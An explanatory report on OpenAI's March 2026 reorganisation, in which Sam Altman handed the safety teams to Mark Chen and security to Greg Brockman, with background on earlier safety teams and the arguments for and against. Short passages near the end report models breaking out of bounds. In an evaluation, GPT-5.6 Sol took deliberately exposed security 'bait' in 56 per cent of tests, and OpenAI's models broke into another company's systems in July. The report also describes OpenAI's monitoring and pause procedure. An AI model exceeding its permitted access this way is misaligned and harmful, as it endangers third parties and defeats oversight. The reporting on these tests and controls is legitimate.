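# Sam Altman's Handover of OpenAI's Safety and Security Teams in March 2026

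## Who oversaw safety and security at OpenAI before March 2026

OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. By March 2026 it had roughly 4,500 employees, according to The Information, a technology news site. On 24 March its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that he would no longer directly oversee the safety and security teams. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, took over safety, and Greg Brockman, the president, took over security. Altman wanted to spend the time on raising capital, supply chains and datacenters.

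Altman's direct oversight of OpenAI's safety and security teams was fairly recent. A September 2024 note to staff placed the head of security directly under him. The clearest public statement that the main safety organisation reported to him dates from May 2025, though its wording implies the arrangement began earlier. In the year before that statement, OpenAI closed two of its safety teams. Its board also created a safety committee that included Altman, then reconstituted it without him less than four months later.

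### What the teams do

OpenAI's main safety organisation is Safety Systems. According to an OpenAI job advertisement, *Program Manager, Safety*, its work covers evaluations (tests of what a model can do and how it behaves), safeguards, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and deployment decisions. The Preparedness team, which is part of Safety Systems, deals with the most severe risks. According to another advertisement, *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations*, this team monitors and predicts what the most advanced models can do, and keeps safeguards on track to meet extreme threats.

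Before releasing a model, for example, staff measure how much it would help somebody break into computer systems. They compare the result with the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's published rules for measuring severe risks and choosing safeguards. Around the start of 2026, a new coding model received a "high" risk rating in these cybersecurity evaluations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*.

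The security team protects OpenAI itself from theft and intrusion. It guards model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them can run the model without OpenAI's permission. A typical task is to divide internal information into compartments, so that an intruder with one employee's password cannot reach everything. In *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), OpenAI said it was extending this segmentation and hiring more people for its round-the-clock security operations. According to a biography on the National Cryptologic Foundation's site, Matt Knight, for years the company's security chief, also ran privacy, internal IT and research on the use of AI in cyber defence.

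The two jobs depend on each other. Safeguards on a model do little good if someone steals its weights, because the thief can then remove the safeguards. The Preparedness advertisement also lists security measures among the things its team must keep on track.

A chief executive directly oversees a team when its head reports to him. He has final authority over the company in any case, but the reporting line affects which disputes reach him and how early. For example, testers might find four days before a launch that a model gives usable help with break-ins, and ask for two more weeks. If their head reports to the chief executive, he has to answer the request himself. An executive who oversees the testers and is also responsible for releasing the model may settle the matter alone, and the chief executive may hear of it late or never. Requests for staff and computing power go through the same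 reporting line. However, the reporting line doesn't show how much attention the chief executive gives the team. An hour a month with a distracted chief executive could easily be less useful to a safety team than daily contact with a deputy who cares about the work.

### Superalignment and AGI Readiness

OpenAI's best-known safety team lasted less than a year. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment*, published on 5 July 2023, announced a team that would work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It conceded that the standard method of the time, training models on human judgements of their answers, would fail once people could no longer judge those answers reliably. The team planned to build an automated researcher roughly as capable as a human one, then use vast amounts of computing power to multiply its work. As a check, the team would deliberately train badly behaved models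 and see whether its tests caught them. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team and had four years to do the work.

OpenAI had also promised the team computing power, or "compute". Lawfare, a site on law and national security, describes the promise as 20 per cent of OpenAI's computing resources, but the original wording covered only 20 per cent of the compute that OpenAI had "secured to date", spread over four years. Because OpenAI's computing capacity was growing fast, that was a shrinking share of the total. Fortune (2024) referred in May to reports that the company had failed to supply the promised compute, and Leike wrote that his team had been "struggling for compute" and "sailing against the wind".

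Sutskever and Leike both resigned in mid-May 2024. Leike gave his reasons publicly on 17 May. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) quotes him as saying that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about the company's core priorities "for quite some time" and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Bloomberg reported the same day that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would fold the team's work into its wider research.

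Leike's complaint was about priorities, and it is hard to turn it into a complaint about reporting lines. His team had a co-founder at its head and still, by his account, went short. There is a complication. OpenAI's board had fired Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him within days, and Sutskever had sat on that board. Goldman and Kahn write that Sutskever then seemed to disappear from view. So the team may have lost its advocate at the top months before it lost its leaders, in which case its history says something about the value of access after all. The departures went on through the summer. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had quit in April, told Fortune (2024) in August that about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the safety of AGI were still there. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work better than people.)

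The AGI Readiness team closed in October 2024, on milder terms. Its leader, Miles Brundage, advised OpenAI's executives and board on how prepared the company and the world were for AGI. *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* gives mostly personal and professional reasons for his departure: he wanted to publish more freely and be less biased, and he had already told the leadership most of what he thought it needed to do. The teams he had led over six years had started OpenAI's external red teaming programme and produced its first system cards, which describe a model's abilities and risks.

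Brundage wrote in his post that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, a sentence that critics of OpenAI often repeat. He added that OpenAI's leaders would not dispute this, and that being on track to be ready in time was a separate question. His economists moved under the company's new chief economist, and the rest of his staff joined other teams. Some of the projects went to Josh Achiam, who was building a new group called Mission Alignment. An OpenAI spokesperson told CNBC that the company fully supported Brundage's decision.

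Leike left in protest and Brundage did not, so the two closures are weak evidence for any single account of OpenAI's attitude to safety. But both closures dispersed a group with its own name and leader among teams run by other people.

### Altman and the board's committee

On 28 May 2024, eleven days after Leike's posts, OpenAI's board formed a Safety and Security Committee to advise the full board on critical safety and security decisions. Its first task was to review the company's processes over 90 days. OpenAI (2024) named four directors to lead it: Bret Taylor as chair, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman. Five employees joined them: Aleksander Madry (preparedness), Lilian Weng (safety systems), John Schulman (alignment science), Knight (security) and Jakub Pachocki, who had succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist.

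Six of the committee's nine founding members worked for OpenAI, including Altman, the chief executive, whose decisions it would review. Paul Nakasone, a retired general, joined in June as the fourth outsider. The design had the advantage of including people who knew the models, but it was a weak check on Altman.

On 16 September 2024, at the end of the review, the board made the committee what OpenAI called an independent oversight body, with authority to delay a model's release. Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair, and the other members were D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman. OpenAI's announcement listed the new members but did not mention that Altman was no longer one of them. Fortune reported his departure in its headline, *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* (Morris, 2024).

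OpenAI said in the same announcement it had reorganised its research, safety and policy teams to bring them closer together. The idea of linking safety work more closely to research was therefore at least eighteen months old when Chen took over the safety teams.

### How the teams came to report to Altman

Altman took more direct control of part of safety and security nine days after the committee changed. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and two senior research leaders resigned on 25 September 2024. Altman's note to staff, which Neowin's *OpenAI leadership shakeup* prints in full, named six people who would now report to him, including Achiam, Chen, Pachocki, and Knight as chief information security officer. Murati had led the technical organisation, which suggests that her departure removed a layer of management between Altman and at least some of the six. Weng, who ran Safety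 Systems, was not on the list.

Altman also wrote that he had spent most of the past year or so on the non-technical parts of OpenAI and looked forward to spending most of his time on the technical and product parts. The Superalignment team existed mostly within that year.

The next reshuffle came on 24 March 2025, a year to the day before the handover. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, took charge of day-to-day business, and Chen, to whom the safety teams would later report, rose from senior vice president to chief research officer. The company said that Altman would turn more towards research and products, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI expands COO’s role as Altman focuses on research and products* (2025). In OpenAI's *Leadership updates* (2025), Altman did not mention his own role but wrote that Chen would "push the frontier in capability and safety" and integrate research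 closely with product development. BNN Bloomberg expected Chen to play a key part in weighing safety against new releases.

On 7 May 2025, Altman told staff in a message published by OpenAI (2025), "I will increase my focus on Research, Compute, and Safety Systems". He said these would continue to report directly to him, and that the purpose was to build superintelligence safely and with the infrastructure it required. In the same message, he announced that Fidji Simo, then the head of Instacart and a member of OpenAI's board, would become chief executive of Applications. She would run the business and operational side of the company and report to him.

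Altman gave up part of this remit ten months later. The word "continue" means that Safety Systems already reported to him in May 2025, an arrangement that may have begun after Murati left. He also mentioned the safety organisation in the same sentence as compute, which would soon require hundreds of billions of dollars. He evidently thought at the time that he could give more time to both.

In August, a Verge newsletter, *The power shift inside OpenAI*, described Altman as more interested in raising trillions for computing projects than in managing daily operations. Asked whether OpenAI might become like Google's parent company, Altman listed a consumer business, an infrastructure project, a research lab and a collection of newer ventures, and said, "I can't run four companies." According to the newsletter, he would probably keep five direct reports: Brockman, Chen, Pachocki, the hardware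 executive Peter Welinder, and Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety.

The five do not include a security chief, and the May 2025 message does not mention security. Knight reported to Altman in September 2024, and Altman's March 2026 announcement that he was handing over security suggests that it was still under him then. How closely he supervised security between those dates is much less clear than it is for safety.

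### The people in charge in March 2026

Heidecke still ran Safety Systems. He had joined OpenAI in 2021 as an AI safety analyst and succeeded Weng in 2024, according to The Next Web. *Johannes Heidecke* (2025), an April contributor page from the Singapore Conference on AI, lists him as head of safety systems.

Altman announced a new head of preparedness only seven weeks before the organisation that included the role got a new boss. Madry had moved from the post to other work in July 2024, and his successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had left it by April 2025 for a hands-on job in healthcare applications. OpenAI then spread the work over several teams. In December 2025 it advertised for a new head, who would develop threat models, run capability evaluations and set risk thresholds from within Safety Systems, as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. The base salary was up to $555,000. On 3 February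 2026 Altman announced that Dylan Scandinaro had taken the job. Tang notes in *OpenAI fills safety job listed at US$555,000 with Anthropic hire* that he came from a safety team at Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals. Scandinaro wrote of "risks of extreme and even irrecoverable harm" and of having little time.

Security had also just lost its most senior veteran, Knight, who was OpenAI's first security hire in 2020 and announced his resignation on 26 January 2026. Storyboard18 (2026) still called him the chief information security officer, but that title seems outdated. Dane Stuckey, who had held that position at the data-analytics company Palantir, took it at OpenAI in October 2024, at first alongside Knight, according to SecurityWeek's *Dane Stuckey Joins OpenAI as CISO*. Knight later became vice president of security products, his title in Fordham University's *Fireside Chat*. Stuckey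 was therefore very probably the head of security when the team passed to Brockman.

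## What Altman told staff on 24 March 2026 and who took over

Altman announced the handover on Tuesday, 24 March 2026, in a staff memo that also covered a new model, the end of a video app and a new name for Simo's organisation. Almost everything known about the memo comes from two reports. Stephanie Palazzolo and Amir Efrati broke the story in The Information, and Alex Heath (2026) gave a second account in *Why OpenAI killed Sora* after spending part of the day at OpenAI's headquarters. The two accounts agree on where the teams went and quote the same phrases about the new model, so the reporters had probably seen the text.

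The Information reported that Altman had "relinquished direct oversight" of the two teams to focus on raising capital, supply chains and "building datacenters at unprecedented scale". In the article, only the phrase about datacenters is a quotation from Altman. Many retellings repeat "direct oversight", but that is the reporters' description, and Altman may have put it differently.

### The new reporting lines

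Altman moved the safety teams into OpenAI's research organisation, which Chen led, and the security team into Scaling, the engineering organisation that Brockman led. Simo continued to report to Altman, and her organisation got a new name.

| Team | Reported to before the memo | Place after the memo |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams, under Johannes Heidecke | Altman | Research, under Mark Chen, who reports to Altman |
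| Security team, very probably under Dane Stuckey | Altman, though the record is thin after 2024 | Scaling, under Greg Brockman, who reports to Altman |
| Product organisation, under Fidji Simo | Altman | Still Altman; renamed from Applications to AGI Deployment |

Parekh's newsletter post on the changes, *AI*, quotes The Information's article at length, including its summary that OpenAI was "narrowing CEO Altman's direct reports". If Altman still had the five direct reports predicted in *The power shift inside OpenAI*, removing Heidecke left him with four besides Simo.

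The memo put at least one manager between each team and the chief executive. There may have been more, because neither account specifies whether Heidecke would report directly to Chen or to somebody below him. Scandinaro, the new head of preparedness, was further removed from Altman, since warnings from that role would presumably pass through Heidecke and then Chen.

The reported parts of the memo do not suggest that Altman gave up final authority. He could still overrule Chen on a safety question or ask Heidecke for a briefing.

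### Mark Chen

Chen joined OpenAI in 2018 and helped design the image generator DALL-E, the coding model Codex and the o1 reasoning models, according to NeuronFeed's profile page *Mark Chen*. He led research jointly with Pachocki.

The research organisation develops OpenAI's models, so Chen became responsible both for making the next model as capable as possible and for the staff who would test whether it was dangerous. His brief had covered both since his promotion a year earlier, and the memo also put the testing staff under him.

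### Greg Brockman

Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, had a larger and less clearly defined job. He had been the first chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, and he more or less ran OpenAI in its early years, while Altman was still president of the start-up investor Y Combinator. He lost his board seat when the board fired Altman in November 2023, and he took a sabbatical from August to November 2024. Goldman (2025), in *Meet the power broker of the AI age*, cites press reports that Brockman and Altman had agreed on the break because Brockman's demanding style had caused tension within teams. OpenAI's spokesperson told her the decision was Brockman's own.

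Scaling dates from Brockman's return. He told Goldman that the group merged the deep learning engineers from OpenAI's research and product sides. Its job was to make sure the company had enough computing power to train and run its models, and used that power efficiently. The work ranged from training new models to running ChatGPT day to day. The security team therefore joined the organisation that ran many of the systems the team had to protect.

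Brockman also led the datacenter programme. Peter Hoeschele reported to him as head of Stargate, OpenAI's project to build giant datacenters. In October 2025 Brockman and Lisa Su, chief executive of the chipmaker AMD, presented a deal for chips that would draw roughly six gigawatts of power.

Altman was therefore giving up security to work on datacenters, and giving it to the executive who already ran the datacenter build-out. The two men may have divided the datacenter work between them. Hoeschele told Goldman that "Sam is laying out our vision, and Greg is making it a reality", which would leave Altman with the investors and heads of government, and Brockman with the engineering and the suppliers. But Brockman had also led the negotiations with AMD, so their roles overlapped. Neither account of the memo mentions Brockman giving up any duty in exchange for security.

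It is hard to tell how much time Brockman had for the security team. In an organisation chart updated two days after the memo, The Information says that he reports to Altman and "spends most of his time writing code", which would leave little time for managing. However, The Information had printed the same sentence in November 2025 and printed it again in July 2026. It is a standing description that nobody seems to have revised after the handover, so it may not reflect how he was spending his time that week.

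It also fits badly with Goldman's November 2025 portrait of Brockman negotiating with chipmakers, appearing on television and travelling to Tokyo, where he was seen with President Trump. Brockman's own account is somewhere between the two, and in all three descriptions he is busy with something other than security. He told reporters in July 2026 that during the previous year he had been "very focused" on "the compute side and on the model execution side", according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

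### Spud

Altman told staff in the memo that OpenAI had finished pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for a model codenamed Spud. He expected a "very strong model" in "a few weeks". He wrote that the team believed the model could "really accelerate the economy" and that "things are moving faster than many of us expected."

After pretraining a model, a company still has to refine it and test it for release, so the safety teams changed managers just before one of their busiest periods.

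Spud was almost certainly GPT-5.5. On 31 March, OpenAI (2026) still called GPT-5.4 its most capable model. GPT-5.5 was out by 24 April, according to Heath's *I asked OpenAI's research leaders if AI will take their jobs* (2026), and a month is a fair reading of "a few weeks". An AI-generated page on gentic.news, *OpenAI Finishes GPT-5.5 'Spud' Pretraining, Halts Sora for Compute* (2026), called the match "likely" on 5 April, but it is weaker evidence than the dates.

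### The end of Sora

Altman told staff that OpenAI would close Sora, its app for making short videos with AI, which was about six months old. It would also close the programming interface through which other companies used the Sora model. He said this would free computing power for Spud. Employees had complained that Sora took up too much of the company's computing power while OpenAI was competing with Anthropic and Google.

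The decision to close Sora seems to have been abrupt. According to Heath, OpenAI had updated Sora's content policies only the day before. He explains the closure as a choice about how to use chips. Processors making Sora videos couldn't be used for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, or for its business products, where employees were under great pressure to catch up with Anthropic.

Parekh cites figures from the news site Implicator AI that put Sora's computing costs at roughly $15 million a day and its revenue at less than $500,000 a month. The cost figure is somewhat doubtful because it comes from unnamed "industry estimates", but even a tenth of it would be about ninety times what Sora earned.

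The closure also ended a deal with Disney. In December 2025 the two companies had struck a licensing agreement that would let users put Disney characters into their videos, and Disney planned to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. Disney abandoned the investment after the closure, a person familiar with the matter told The Information. Heath describes the deal as a "handshake" one. The investment was only planned, so OpenAI did not have to return any money. eWeek's *OpenAI Cleaned House and Threw Out Sora, Disney, and More* reports that Disney publicly said it respected OpenAI's decision to leave the video business.

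Sora's researchers kept their jobs and moved to world simulation, training models to predict how a physical environment will behave. Altman wrote that this work would help robotics in the longer term. Bill Peebles, the head of Sora, told colleagues on Slack that the goal was "automating the physical economy".

### AGI Deployment

Simo's organisation changed its name from Applications to AGI Deployment, but its products were much the same. A week earlier, OpenAI had told employees that it would combine ChatGPT, Codex and its web browser, Atlas, into one desktop "superapp", which was now the organisation's main project. Heath describes Simo's remit as "essentially everything else", meaning everything outside research, scaling and Altman's own responsibilities.

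In the passages that reporters have quoted, Altman did not announce that OpenAI had built AGI, and a product group can call itself AGI Deployment in anticipation. Fortune (2026) still called Simo "CEO of AGI deployment" in August, when it looked back on her departure in July.

### The work Altman turned to

Raising capital is the easiest of Altman's three new priorities to measure. On the day of the memo, OpenAI was close to securing about $10 billion from investors including Andreessen Horowitz and Abu Dhabi's MGX. That would take its funding round past $120 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Set to Raise $10 Billion From MGX, Coatue, Thrive* (2026). A week later OpenAI closed the round at $122 billion, which valued the company at $852 billion. It also enlarged its credit line with a group of banks to about $4.7 billion, none of which it had drawn.

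Three companies supplied most of the money. Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion, and Nvidia and SoftBank $30 billion each, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reports. But $35 billion of Amazon's share depended on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone, so only about $87 billion of the $122 billion round was firmly committed.

Altman raised almost all of this money, roughly $110 billion, before 24 March, while the safety and security teams still reported to him. It was by far the largest round in OpenAI's history. The round was therefore not a result of the handover, though he may have given the teams too little attention while raising it.

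In 2025, OpenAI had spoken of commitments of about $1.4 trillion for some 30 gigawatts of computing capacity. By February 2026 it was telling investors to expect about $600 billion in spending by 2030, a person familiar with the plans told Fortune (2026). Spread evenly over five years, that is $120 billion a year, so the record round would cover about one year. OpenAI's revenue at the end of March was $2 billion a month.

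The two totals are hard to compare. In April OpenAI was still aiming for 30 gigawatts by 2030, according to Converge Digest's *OpenAI Targets 30GW AI Compute Buildout by 2030* (2026), so it had not obviously halved its ambitions. The totals may differ partly because of the dates each covers and partly because of who pays for construction when OpenAI rents capacity.

Datacenter capacity is measured in gigawatts because electricity limits how many chips a datacenter can run. One gigawatt can power roughly 750,000 American homes. In January 2025 OpenAI set a goal of securing 10 gigawatts in the United States by 2029. OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced on 29 April that the company had already passed that mark, adding more than 3 gigawatts in the previous 90 days. Those 90 days began in late January, so more than half of them fell before the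 memo.

OpenAI had secured the 10 gigawatts by signing contracts, but much of the capacity had yet to be built, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal* reports that an expansion of the Stargate site in Texas had fallen through, and that OpenAI had paused a British project because of energy prices and dropped a Norwegian site.

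The Wall Street Journal reported in April that OpenAI had missed several monthly revenue targets, and that Sarah Friar, its chief financial officer, had warned colleagues that the company might have trouble paying for future computing contracts. Altman and Friar called the claims "ridiculous" (Fortune, 2026). Either way, financing on this scale could plausibly be full-time work for a chief executive.

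"Supply chains" is the vaguest of the three priorities. In the passages Parekh quotes from The Information's article, Altman does not explain the term. The reporters noted that OpenAI had been developing its own server chips and discussing deals for its own datacenters and power sources, but had recently shifted towards renting more cloud servers. A week later OpenAI listed five cloud providers and five sources of chips, including its own design, which it was developing with Broadcom. Altman probably meant keeping those suppliers on schedule.

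### Gaps in the record and errors in the retelling

OpenAI does not appear to have published the memo or formally confirmed its contents, though it did publish Altman's May 2025 message to staff. Its long funding announcement of 31 March 2026 doesn't mention the handover. The evidence for the new reporting lines is still good, because two well-sourced reports agree and later events fit them. For instance, when Heidecke resigned that summer, Chen commented for OpenAI on the future of its safety work, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure*.

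Altman's stated reason for giving up the teams was that he wanted the time for other work. In the quoted passages, he doesn't explain why he chose Chen and Brockman, why safety belonged in research and security in Scaling, or why the two teams should go to different people. He may have explained this in the memo or at a meeting, but until the full text comes out, any account of his reasoning on these points is a reconstruction.

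The quoted passages also don't mention the board's Safety and Security Committee or the Preparedness Framework, probably because Altman changed neither. It is unclear when the security team moved. The Information wrote that Altman "moved" the safety team but that the security team "will move", without giving a date.

Retellings soon introduced mistakes, including one that reverses the meaning of the change. SiliconSnark's *Sam Altman Delegated AI Safety to Go Build Datacenters* (2026), a satirical piece from 26 March, calls Chen OpenAI's "Chief Risk Officer". Chen was the chief research officer, so he ran the organisation that built the models. In a bank, a chief risk officer oversees the people who make the deals and ideally answers to none of them, so a reader who trusted the wrong title would conclude that Altman had given safety to an independent overseer.

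Smith's AI-generated article, *Sam Altman Steps Down from OpenAI Safety Oversight*, describes Sutskever as a chief scientist who still oversaw safety, almost two years after he had left the company. Its headline also omits "direct", which makes it sound as though Altman had given up his authority over safety as well as the reporting line.

Other errors concern the rest of the memo. MindStudio reports that Altman publicly confirmed Spud was finished, but he had told only his staff. Machine Herald (2026), another AI-written page, reports that OpenAI would build Sora's video features into ChatGPT. According to both first-hand accounts, OpenAI had once planned to do this but dropped the plan along with the app.

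## The case for moving safety into research and freeing the CEO to raise money

Altman explained the handover only in terms of his own time, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have publicly defended the rest of the design that month. The fullest defence came from Chen in July 2026 and from Brockman in August and September, when they were explaining later changes. Their remarks are therefore weak evidence of what Altman was thinking in March, but they are the best available explanation of why a company might want its safety staff to report to its head of research.

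### Safety staff inside research

In a July memo to staff that put the safety teams under one of his deputies, Chen wrote that OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" and that release cycles had shortened too, Zeff reported in WIRED. According to Chen, the result was "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". He told WIRED that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product, and launch decisions".

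In August, Brockman said more broadly that a further reorganisation would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*.

The argument for moving safety into research is that a safety team has more options while a model is still in training. Once the model is nearly finished, the team can train it to refuse some requests, add filters, restrict who gets access or ask for a delay. Earlier, it can also change the data the model learns from, the tasks it practises on and the behaviour it gets rewarded for. Shorter release cycles make the late fixes harder, because a month of testing takes up most of a six-week cycle but only a small part of a year-long one.

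Astra, the model OpenAI announced in early September 2026, is a good example. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) credits the model's better behaviour to work at several stages, including pretraining and reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives a score for each attempt. OpenAI then gave its models extremely hard hacking tasks and left the surrounding security systems exposed as bait. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, went for the bait in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra never did. Nobody could have produced all of that improvement in the last weeks before launch. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of OpenAI's organisational structure, because much else changed between the two models.

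Moving safety into research may also improve relations between safety staff and other researchers. When OpenAI folded the Superalignment team into research in May 2024, several AI safety experts told The Information that separating the team might have been a mistake from the start, partly because it can create an "us-versus-them dynamic". A researcher who knows the safety staff mainly as the people who delay launches has little reason to bring them an odd result early. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) adds that a central risk team can become a place where people file warnings and nobody acts on them.

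However, the safety teams already did some of their work during model development before March. Heidecke had worked on alignment and rule-based reward systems, which score a model's answers against written rules during training, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. The head of preparedness was also supposed to work across research, policy and product, as SiliconANGLE reported when OpenAI advertised the job. So the move could at most make contact between safety and research easier and more frequent.

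### A dangerous ability found midway through training

Suppose a new model is six weeks into a ten-week reinforcement learning run. On a Monday, a researcher reading its logs notices that it has broken into a test server through a flaw nobody knew about. The table shows who would probably hear of it, and when. The timings are invented but realistic.

| Who | Safety teams report to Altman | Safety teams sit inside research |
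|---|---|---|
| Researchers on the training run | Monday | Monday |
| Chen | Monday or Tuesday | Monday or Tuesday |
| Safety staff | The same week if a researcher tells them; otherwise at the next scheduled test, perhaps weeks later | Monday or Tuesday, through shared meetings and logs |
| Security team | When the safety staff or Altman call it in | When Chen's organisation calls in Brockman's |
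| Altman | Within hours of Heidecke learning of it | When Chen decides to tell him |

Integration gets the news sooner to people who can do something about the model. By Wednesday, Chen could have paused the run, changed the rewards or asked to move the model to more isolated machines. However, Altman may hear later, and in Chen's words rather than Heidecke's. Supporters of the move have to think the earlier warning to research is worth that drawback. For most findings it probably is, because many such alarms turn out to be false and a chief executive can't repair a reward system himself.

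OpenAI faced a real version of this problem on 7 August 2026, when it concluded that Astra, still unreleased, might have "critical" hacking abilities, the highest level in the Preparedness Framework. It responded by extending its monitoring to every use of the model with tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the alarm procedure in place by then. When the monitoring system finds a likely breach of an important security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams together. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

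Under that rule, all three teams learn of the problem at the same time, whoever their managers are. This weakens the argument for integration, because it suggests that a company can get much of the benefit from a good alarm procedure without changing who reports to whom. But an alarm only catches what somebody has programmed it to look for. Integration helps most when a researcher thinks a log looks a bit strange and mentions it to a safety colleague at the next desk.

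The argument fails if early knowledge doesn't lead to early action. Chen would be weighing a pause against his own training schedule, and The Next Web reports that critics think a safety team inside research has less leverage to delay a product. The argument also fails if warnings don't get through to leaders. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) acknowledges that one OpenAI team had seen warning signs in late May, but that the leaders who handled a security incident in early July had not grasped them.

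### The chief executive's time

Altman himself gave the second argument, which rests on the claim that computing power limited what OpenAI could do. The company's own figures fit this claim. Its datacenter capacity grew from 200 megawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 gigawatts in 2025, while its annualised revenue rose from $2 billion to more than $20 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals its data center capacity tripled to 1.9GW in 2025* (2026). That is roughly $10 billion of yearly revenue per gigawatt in both years. If the ratio held, each gigawatt Altman secured would bring in more revenue a year than most software companies earn.

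The figures don't prove that capacity was the cause. OpenAI tied its datacenter investments to growth milestones, so revenue also drove capacity. But the closure of Sora, on the same day as the handover, is hard to explain unless chips were scarce. A week later OpenAI called durable access to compute "the strategic advantage". In September, Brockman still described the company as "so compute bottlenecked" in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*.

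Supporters then have to show that Altman was the right person to spend his time on it. An investor putting in $30 billion will expect to deal with the chief executive, and so will a head of government deciding whether to give a datacenter priority on the grid. Chen could not easily stand in for Altman in those meetings, but he could supervise safety testing, and he might do it better because he understood the models in more detail. Even if Altman were the best person for both jobs, the principle of comparative advantage implies that OpenAI would gain by giving him the one where his lead over the next candidate was widest.

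More computing power could also help the safety teams directly. OpenAI estimated in August that its new monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitored, which is a large amount at OpenAI's scale. Leike's team had complained in 2024 of being short of compute. A chief executive may help such a team more by doubling the supply than by reading its reports, provided that the team gets its share.

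The claim that only Altman could raise the money is too strong. Bloomberg reported that Friar, the finance chief, confirmed on CNBC on the day of the memo that OpenAI was seeking additional funds. Most of the record round also came before the handover.

It is also unclear how much time Altman gained, because nobody has published how much he had been spending on the two teams. An hour a week would have been almost no gain, while a day a week would have been a large one but would also have taken a lot of his attention away from the teams. The best reply is that Chen could plausibly do the same work in less time because he already knew the technical background.

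The argument holds only while money and chips are OpenAI's main constraints. In the September interview Brockman said that safety, security and alignment were "becoming almost the bottleneck to development". If he was right, then by the same reasoning Altman should return his attention to the teams he gave up. OpenAI had already applied this reasoning in March 2025, when Altman moved in the opposite direction from the 2026 handover and turned towards research and products.

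### Security with the engineers

The argument for putting security in Scaling is a reconstruction. Scaling ran the systems, and protecting them is largely engineering work, such as isolating a program that runs untrusted code, closing a network route or removing access that staff no longer need. A security team outside the engineering organisation can find a weakness, but must then persuade engineers with other deadlines to fix it. If the team is inside, one executive can order the repair and assign people to it.

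Brockman has given two examples that support this. He told Stratechery that early in 2026 OpenAI began thinking about how to build the most secure sandbox it could on cloud infrastructure, and put some of its best engineers on the job. (A sandbox is an isolated environment in which a model can run code.) His second example is that later in the year the company moved 25 per cent of its production engineers to securing its own systems. An executive in charge of both groups can make such a transfer without asking a colleague to give up staff.

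Neither example is decisive. Brockman said the sandbox project started in the first quarter, and only the last week of that quarter came after the handover, so the engineers probably didn't need the security team in their organisation to start it. He described the transfer of engineers after OpenAI's models had broken into another company's systems in July, when almost any management would have found the staff.

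The argument also covers only part of security work. It is strongest for model weights and the machines that run them, which are what a thief would most want. It is weaker for employees' laptops and office locks, which Scaling did not build, and better datacenter engineering only partly addresses the risk of staff copying confidential files.

A more serious problem is that the memo put safety and security under different executives, whose only common manager was Altman. In the example above, moving the dangerous model to more isolated machines would require Chen's and Brockman's teams to agree. The integration Brockman praised in August included security, and the March arrangement did not really provide that.

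Putting security in Scaling would fail if Brockman let the need for computing power override it, or had no time for it. The two needs do conflict. OpenAI wrote in August that its stricter controls had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", which the head of Scaling would normally have every reason to avoid. Brockman also soon had less time. On 3 April, ten days after the memo, Simo began medical leave and he took over the product organisation, according to Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026). A capable security chief could run the team with little help from Brockman, but would still need his backing to slow down a training run.

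### Reactions in March 2026

No OpenAI employee appears to have spoken on the record about the handover in March 2026, and no named researcher or commentator outside the company seems to have endorsed it that month. The experts who told The Information that integration could be a good idea said so in May 2024, about a different reorganisation. One objection to that earlier change was that it seemed to concentrate power under Altman, which does not apply to the 2026 handover.

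Some coverage paid little attention to the handover. On 25 March, The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally* led with the Spud model, the renaming of Simo's organisation and the end of Sora. Editors may have thought the handover routine, but a new model and the closure of a famous app would have taken precedence over most management news. The employees' silence is also hard to interpret, because people who work at OpenAI rarely discuss internal memos under their own names.

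## The case against the change, and the record of Altman's oversight

There are two objections to the handover. The first is that the safety teams lost regular time with Altman and a way to reach him without going through another executive. The second is that they now reported to executives with conflicts of interest, because Chen also had to produce better models and Brockman had to supply the computing power for them.

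The two objections call for different remedies. Altman could have addressed the objection about attention by taking the teams back, or just by meeting with Heidecke every week. Neither step would have done much to reduce conflicts of interest, because Altman also had models to sell and investors to satisfy. Someone worried about those conflicts would want a head of safety who reported to the board, or at least one whom Chen could not overrule.

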